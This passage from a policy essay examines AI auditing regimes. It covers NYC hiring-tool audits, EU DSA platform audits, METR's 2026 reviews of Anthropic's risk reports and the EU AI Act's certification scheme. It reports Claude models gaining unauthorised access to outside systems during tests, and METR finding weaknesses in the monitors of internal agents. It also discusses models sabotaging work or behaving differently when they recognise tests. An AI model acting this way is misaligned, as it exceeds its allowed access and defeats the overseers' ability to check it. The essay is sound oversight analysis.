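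The scheme's main weakness was in how it determined who needed an audit. Measurement was a smaller problem, because a second auditor with the same data could repeat this arithmetic. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. If two employers buy the same software, and one gives the score the most weight while the other weighs it equally with an interview, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its use of the tool.

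*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with New York vacancies at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the job market.

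The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that the law didn't cover their use of it, and others may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published audits were very favourable, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and *Null Compliance* reports that auditors told them many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Some clients had also paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, the auditors said. Employers had a fairly clear reason to withhold bad results. The city could fine them up to $1,500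 per violation per day, about $550,000 over a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

City officials were unlikely to find the missing audits because they relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know what software has screened them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department. The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted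 the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Frontier AI laws leave companies less room to argue that they aren't covered. A developer with $2 billion in revenue can't get below the Illinois threshold by describing its decisions differently. *Null Compliance* similarly recommends that rules for hiring tools cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Illinois also requires each large developer to send its audit report to the state, so officials should notice if one is missing. New York City has no central collection of reports.

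But a developer in Illinois has much the same freedom to choose what it promises as a New York employer has to decide whether the law applies. The Comptroller's 17 potential problems also suggest that the officials who receive these reports may miss flaws in them. A state office without technical staff could easily accept a poor audit of a frontier model, especially if it sees only a redacted copy.

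### Large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent for auditing a broad duty to manage risk. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to hire an independent auditor every year. These services must also assess "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health (Article 34), and mitigate them (Article 35). The wording is about as open as that of Article 55 of the AI Act.

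The first reports appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. So auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them, at least on some subjects. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, counted the opinions on individual obligations:

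| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The platforms may well have improved. A Commission official said in November 2024 that auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). But the percentages in each round add up to 100, so they appear to exclude obligations on which an auditor gave no opinion. If auditors withhold opinions where a platform is most likely to be in breach, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform's behaviour stays the same.

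Auditors were much more cautious about systemic risk. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 reports and found that most opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments. Auditors declined to give an opinion for four services, and only X, formerly Twitter, received negative ones. Almost all opinions were positive on one narrow provision, the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, because compliance is easy to check. For the broader provisions, which had no settled benchmarks, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk it identified to a safeguard.

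The auditors were open about some of these limits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes the contract between the accounting firm EY and Meta, under which EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. EY's report left Meta to define ambiguous terms, so the audit criteria for Facebook were the words of the DSA plus "management's definition" where Meta had one. For example, Facebook had defined "without undue delay" in one provision as 72 hours. On those terms, an auditor can check whether Facebook met that deadline but won't consider whether it is too slow.

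The same thing happened with a duty to assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment. They didn't identify any feature that should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

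In its report on YouTube, EY also expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. Much of the public concern about these platforms involves the algorithms that choose what users see. An AI auditor taking the same approach would report on a developer's paperwork and give no opinion on the model.

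Illinois auditors will have a good excuse for relying on the developer's definitions, but the DSA auditors had a wider mandate. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the law itself, and the EU's detailed rules call for an analysis of whether safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". That is close to an adequacy assessment, but the auditors mostly produced compliance audits. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could do the same unless the licensing rules force them to state and defend their own standard.

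Holznagel would rather auditors interpreted the law and sometimes disagreed, because their competing views could help regulators and courts settle what it requires. That would make audits less predictable for platforms, and the Commission might later disagree with an auditor that had taken a firm position. Albert thinks fear of legal liability in that situation helps explain the auditors' caution. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers might reduce this fear.

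### How X replaced a critical auditor

Auditors declined to give an opinion on systemic risk for four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), all of which the Commission was investigating. A coalition of large audit firms had advised its members to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37 and notes that EY said Meta had cooperated fully and placed no limits on the audit. The practice means that auditors give the least scrutiny to the duties that platforms are most likely to have broken.

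X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions even though X was also under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X's policy is to leave more borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up added to the risk.

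X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired BDO, a member of the coalition, for the second round. BDO followed the coalition's advice and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

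Albert infers that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The timing fits, but companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, and some EU laws require them to. X's motive matters less than its ability to switch auditors, which replaced critical findings with no findings at all. The switch and the Gujarat experiment, in which the same firms reported differently depending on who hired them, together make a fairly strong case against letting an AI developer choose its own auditor. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would both allow a developer to change auditors as X did.

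The DSA at least makes such a switch visible, because platforms must publish both the audit and their response to it. The Commission can also act without an auditor's help. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, but was still investigating the company's handling of systemic risk.

### Which AI findings a second auditor could repeat

The Gujarat reform depended on re-checks. An engineering college could visit the same chimney, typically ten days after the auditor, measure the same pollutant by the same method and compare the result with a numerical limit. The auditor's bonus also depended on re-checks, because it was calculated by comparing the auditor's reading with a trusted one.

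Some AI audit work could be rechecked similarly. Suppose an auditor puts 400 dangerous requests to a model and reports two harmful answers, and a second laboratory draws another 400 requests from the same pool and gets 12. If both tested the same model properly, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only a little over 1% of the time, so a regulator would have good reason to ask the auditor for its logs.

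Even this is harder than measuring smoke. Developers change their models and the surrounding software constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer would have to preserve the exact version the auditor tested. The second laboratory might also get more harmful answers because its staff were better at getting around safeguards, which would not be evidence of dishonesty. A fixed list of requests would remove that difference, but a developer that obtained the list could train its model to refuse those requests and little else.

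A judgement that a model's risk is acceptable, by contrast, has no later reading to compare it with. A regulator could give the same evidence to a second assessor, but two assessors who agreed might share the same blind spots. The regulator also could not copy Gujarat's accuracy bonus. It would have to pay assessors for agreeing with one another, which would encourage safe, conventional opinions like those the DSA auditors gave.

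Other parts of the reform can work without a known correct answer to check against. A regulator could assign assessors to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry, which would remove much of the incentive to please a client. It would still need a way to catch careless assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could examine which tests an assessor ran, what evidence it ignored and whether its reasoning followed from the results, even though it couldn't measure whether a judgement of acceptable risk was right. Such a review would require the assessor's working papers, but both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers restrict their auditors' note-taking.

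## What outside reviewers found at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

No law in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor, but a few developers have voluntarily opened their records to reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published several reviews of Anthropic in 2026. It had access to non-public evidence, and it challenged one of the company's public claims and found others poorly supported. But it couldn't establish that Anthropic's models were free of dangerous tendencies, and readers can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic withheld the evidence from the public.

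### A low risk, mainly because the models were limited

Anthropic publishes regular reports on how its models might cause a catastrophe. In the August report, which covered the period to July 15, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, for example by quietly sabotaging the code it writes.

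Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Others are that the models probably have no strong abilities they can conceal, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. An auditor could easily check whether a company's monitoring software was running on a given day, but checking the claim about misalignment would require judging how likely a model is to have a fault no one has ever seen.

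In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their conclusion is therefore temporary, since each new model is more capable than the last.

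They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the company used the same methods in 2027 and again rated the risk "low", that would be weak evidence that the risk was still low.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

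Anthropic's public report omitted specific weaknesses in the monitoring of its models, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This was a sensible precaution, because a model with access to this information might exploit the weaknesses. But after seeing the examples in the internal version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the redactions made Anthropic look safer than it was. Illinois officials, who will see only redacted audits, could be misled in the same way.

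### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's next two publications, both from November 5, were about AI that helps build AI. This is a safety concern because it could let a developer produce new models faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for such acceleration.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

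In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

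METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's measurements of them.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. METR wouldn't have been surprised by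 a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

Its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase was even more subjective. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that they worked about 12 times faster with the best internal model, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted evidence. A second auditor couldn't repeat the work from the published version, and Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had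 to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What repeated reviews can uncover

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research once before, in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic's case had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By the autumn, METR was working with benchmark trends, training metrics and interviews, which were much better evidence than the survey, though the answer was still uncertain.

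Preparing for a review can also turn up problems the company has missed. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found another set of relevant transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

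METR has also tried to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. At Anthropic, one METR researcher spent three weeks trying in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Findings like these are the most useful an audit can produce, because another expert can confirm the weakness and later check the fix.

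### Two kinds of embedded evaluator

Both companies have since agreed to closer and more permanent scrutiny. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on October 15. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study models' internal workings.

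| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six people can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| The developer's control over the text | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

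The difference in scope could matter a lot. An assessor examining a company's monitoring might find that a model behaves oddly after a particular stage of training. An assessor with an employee's access could look up the training records the same day, but one whose agreement covered only monitoring would have to ask for them. But OpenAI's four organisations have different specialities and could notice things that a single team would miss.

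Both companies let the assessors publish, but how much readers learn depends largely on how the companies use their power to redact. For the November assessment, METR accepted that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers almost everything of interest inside an AI company. That is much broader than the "narrow" redactions Anthropic promised its embedded team. A delay could also make a finding less useful. If an assessor discovered a fault a week before a release and published two months later, customers would have used the model for seven weeks without knowing about the fault.

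Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

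### What 3,000 clean tests can establish

Even an assessor with complete access has to rely partly on tests, and there is a mathematical limit to what a clean result can prove. Suppose an assessor gives a model 3,000 tasks on which it could misbehave, and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the solution of:

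(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a large number of tests, n, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or one failure per 1,000 uses.

A limit of one failure in 1,000 might be good enough for a chatbot whose failures are rude answers. But if a company's staff gave a model a million tasks a day, sabotage at that rate would mean 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the assessor would need three million tests with no sabotage.

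The calculation also depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The tests are independent.** If the 3,000 tasks are really 30 situations, each reworded 100 times, the model may react to every version of a situation in the same way. The assessor then has something closer to 30 tests, and the limit rises to about one failure in ten.
- **Someone notices every failure.** If the graders catch only one act of sabotage in five, the limit rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200.
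- **The tests resemble real use.** Suppose every test takes the model less than an hour, but 2% of its real tasks last for days, and it hides mistakes in half of those. It then fails in 1% of all real tasks, ten times the limit, and no number of additional short tests would reveal this.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as a fictional company or an implausibly easy opportunity to misbehave. If a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests, only the other 300 show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test. The limit becomes 3/300, or one failure in 100. If it recognises every test, the results provide no limit. The assessor usually doesn't know what share it recognised.

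This was METR's main disagreement in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For that review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Documents and answers can show how a company ran its tests, but not what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected it was being tested. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its own analysis that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

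Assessors can partly avoid the problem by studying records of ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. But they then depend on what the company's monitoring captures, and may not find a failure until it has done damage. Tests can also do harm. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems.

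These difficulties have led some evaluators to doubt that "verifying" safety claims is the right goal. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR's November assessment shows how much a developer may decide to remove.

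### Four levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would make that difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines particular AI systems for a limited time, taking much of the company's information on trust | Yes |
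| 2 | Examines the company's practices as well as its systems, with deeper access and more checking of what it is told | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Has enough access, over a long enough period, to depend very little on the company's word | Not yet |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, by methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | Not yet |

METR hasn't assigned its reviews to these levels, and they don't fit neatly. The October review considered risks across the company, as a level 2 audit would, but it drew on a single document the company had written, so its evidence was level 1 at best. The November assessment came closer to level 2 because METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and questioning staff. However, it covered only one subject, and METR didn't test the unreleased models to confirm their scores.

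A broader exercise earlier in the year had moved towards level 2. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared internal information, but METR needed their approval for what it disclosed. METR (2026) later judged that, at least for misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising than reviews of one model at its release. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so a review at release would come too late to catch any harm the model did in that time.

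The embedded teams could reach level 2 if they use their access well. Their continuous presence also resembles the higher levels, but they can't yet provide the same confidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it acknowledged that its own review practices wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review. Giving evaluators employee-like logins makes deception harder, but a dishonest company could still keep its most sensitive work on systems they didn't know about.

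### Auditors who can be sent home

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. AI companies also give it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public this year, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too lenient. But the point about authority is hard to answer, because METR lacks the protection of a government bank examiner, whom a bank can't dismiss over a report it dislikes.

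The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would only partly change this, because a developer could still replace an auditor it disliked. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, the new verification scheme is voluntary, so a developer can decide whether to allow any outside review.

A law that placed auditors inside AI developers would have to specify who chooses them, how long they stay and when a company may exclude one. It would also have to limit redactions. If developers could remove any non-public information, as Anthropic could in November, auditors with access to nearly everything might be able to publish very little of it.

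## The EU's certification scheme for high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act makes checks compulsory for some AI products, whereas METR can examine Anthropic's models only while Anthropic allows it. Under the Act, a company may not sell a "high-risk" AI system until a conformity assessment has shown that the system meets the law's requirements. The EU has long used similar schemes for toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI scheme does not cover general-purpose models as such, whose providers have separate duties under Article 55, but lawmakers who wanted to certify frontier models would probably start from it.

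### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI for uses in eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The second is AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, as in robot-assisted surgery.

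A system's use determines whether it is high-risk. If a company builds a CV-sorting tool on a frontier model, the tool needs a conformity assessment but the model doesn't. The same model could answer questions about pathogens for millions of people without falling under the scheme.

A company can also decide that its system poses no significant risk, even if it is in a listed area. The company must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but it doesn't need approval. New York City's employers had similar freedom to decide whether the hiring law covered them. The database at least gives European officials a list of companies to question.

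### From the requirements to the CE mark

Articles 8 to 15 contain what EU product law calls essential requirements. Article 8 obliges the company that makes the system, which the Act calls the provider, to meet the other seven:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life (Article 9);
- use training and test data of suitable quality (Article 10);
- keep technical documentation, and build the system so that it logs events automatically (Articles 11 and 12);
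- give users clear instructions (Article 13);
- design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14);
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Most of these are principles. Article 15, for example, doesn't settle whether a face-recognition system that wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000 is accurate enough. At a station with 100,000 daily passengers, it would flag about ten innocent people a day.

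Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if the text accurately reflects the law, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A maker can use another method but has to show that that method is good enough.

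The maker next carries out the conformity assessment by one of two routes. Under internal control, it checks its own management system, documentation and development process. Under the other route, it applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments.

If the system passes, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for that claim, and adds the CE mark familiar from electrical goods. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the mark as one by which "a provider indicates" conformity, so the mark alone doesn't mean that an outsider has examined the system. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears after the mark.

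### Who needs a notified body

Biometrics is the only one of the eight listed areas that can require an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the assessment routes, and a 2026 amendment adjusted the route for regulated products.

| System | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
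| Biometric system for which standards are missing, or which follows them only in part | A notified body |
| System in any of the other seven areas | The maker |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires. If that law lets makers who follow its standards assess themselves, they must also follow standards covering all the AI requirements |

A maker of software that ranks job applicants or scores exams therefore certifies itself, even if it follows none of the standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

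The maker of a biometric system must have it assessed by an independent notified body until there is a complete set of standards it can follow, after which it may assess the system itself. The EU is in effect treating good standards as a substitute for an independent assessor, which makes sense only if they are precise enough for a company to apply honestly to its own product.

The maker ordinarily chooses its notified body, with two exceptions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the 2026 amendment generally makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission then delegates the work to a notified body, which the developer pays. A frontier developer selling an emotion-recognition service would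 therefore not choose its own assessor. Removing that choice was one of the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

### What a notified body examines

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes two linked examinations by a notified body. The body assesses the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and changing products, and the technical documentation for the particular AI system. Where relevant, it can have full access to the training and testing data. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.

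The notified body can get access to the trained model only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking compliance and made a reasoned request. The AI Office has much broader access when it evaluates a general-purpose model.

Unlike an Illinois auditor, a notified body can stop a maker that needs its certificate from lawfully selling a system. It must refuse the certificate if the system falls short, and it may require retraining if the fault lies in the training data. The maker must declare that it hasn't applied to another notified body at the same time, but Annex VII doesn't expressly prevent it from trying a different one after a refusal.

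### Why the EU postponed the scheme

The duties for the listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Nine days before the first date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The regulation's preamble cites late standards and guidance as reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities and systems for conformity assessment. Without standards, a maker of exam-scoring software would have had to decide for itself which errors to measure and how many to allow. Notified bodies assessing biometric systems would have had the same problem, and two of them could have reached different conclusions about identical products.

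The Commission wanted the start dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. In that case, most makers would assess themselves against the text of Articles 8 to 15 alone.

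A system already on the market before the new date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, if a single unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company could put a CV-sorting tool on sale in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

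### One finished standard

Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI is in place. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including how a company should organise its governance, documentation and control of changes. That scope is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". Following the standard doesn't create a presumption that a product meets Articles 8 to 15, so a biometrics company couldn't use it to avoid a notified body.

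The risk management standard, which would support Article 9, was still a draft when CEN sent it to its members for comment in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development, along with a standard on trustworthiness.

To try to speed up standards, CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional measure in October 2025 that lets them skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. If an expert pointed out that a test for biased results was too easy to pass, companies could keep using the weak test until that version replaced the first.

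Who writes the standards also matters, because following them can replace an outside check. A complainant told the European Ombudsman about discussions with the Commission over the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee responsible for AI. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

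### The PIP breast implants

A standard for management systems can show that a company has good procedures, but its products may still be dangerous. The best-known European example is the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants across Europe with a CE mark.

PIP appointed the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland's job included auditing PIP's quality management system, examining the implants' design and carrying out surveillance after they went on sale. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. The design on file could have been sound, because the fault was in the silicone the factory used.

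Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had reviewed PIP's business records, made unannounced visits and tested the implants. Each check could have caught something that an audit of procedures missed. For instance, invoices might have shown which silicone PIP was buying, and a laboratory could have analysed an implant taken from a shop or hospital.

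In case C-219/15, decided on February 16, 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the medical devices directive put notified bodies under no general duty to carry out unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine manufacturers' business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. This is a weak safeguard against fraud, because a body that looks only at what the manufacturer shows it may never come across such evidence.

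The court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from those bodies (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). National courts had already disagreed on this. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims.

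Less than two months after the judgment, the EU tightened the rules by adopting the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. They must then test a sample of the devices, or samples from the production line, against the approved documentation, so a manufacturer that swaps its materials now runs a real risk of having its product analysed.

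The AI Act's general procedure doesn't include this reform. Annex VII requires "periodic audits" but sets no minimum frequency and doesn't require unannounced ones. The notified body may run more tests on a certified system but doesn't have to. AI medical devices are better covered because their makers follow the medical device procedure.

Software is at least as easy to substitute as silicone. A company could obtain a certificate for one version of a model and then serve customers a cheaper, compressed version that makes more mistakes. The Act requires the company to tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, but PIP also had a duty to make what it had described, and it broke that duty. A notified body could check for substitution by sending test questions to the live service through an ordinary customer account, which would cost far less than visiting a factory.

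### What the scheme would lack for frontier models

To extend the scheme to frontier models, legislators would have to specify which dangerous capabilities to test for, as well as add the models to the list of high-risk uses. Articles 8 to 15 require a system to be safe and accurate enough for its intended purpose, so the maker of a CV-sorting tool can work out from that purpose what to test. But a frontier model has no single purpose, and the worst risks come from uses its developer forbids.

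It would also need standards for those tests. A useful standard on biological weapons would specify the tasks, the skill of the people attempting them, how hard they should try to get around the safeguards, and the result at which a developer must not release the model. EN 18286 specifies none of this. A developer could comply fully and show that managers had reviewed every release, even if those managers routinely accepted too much risk. Europe has taken more than two years since passing the Act to finish a standard for management procedures, and writing tests for catastrophic capabilities is likely to be harder because experts still disagree about how to measure those capabilities.

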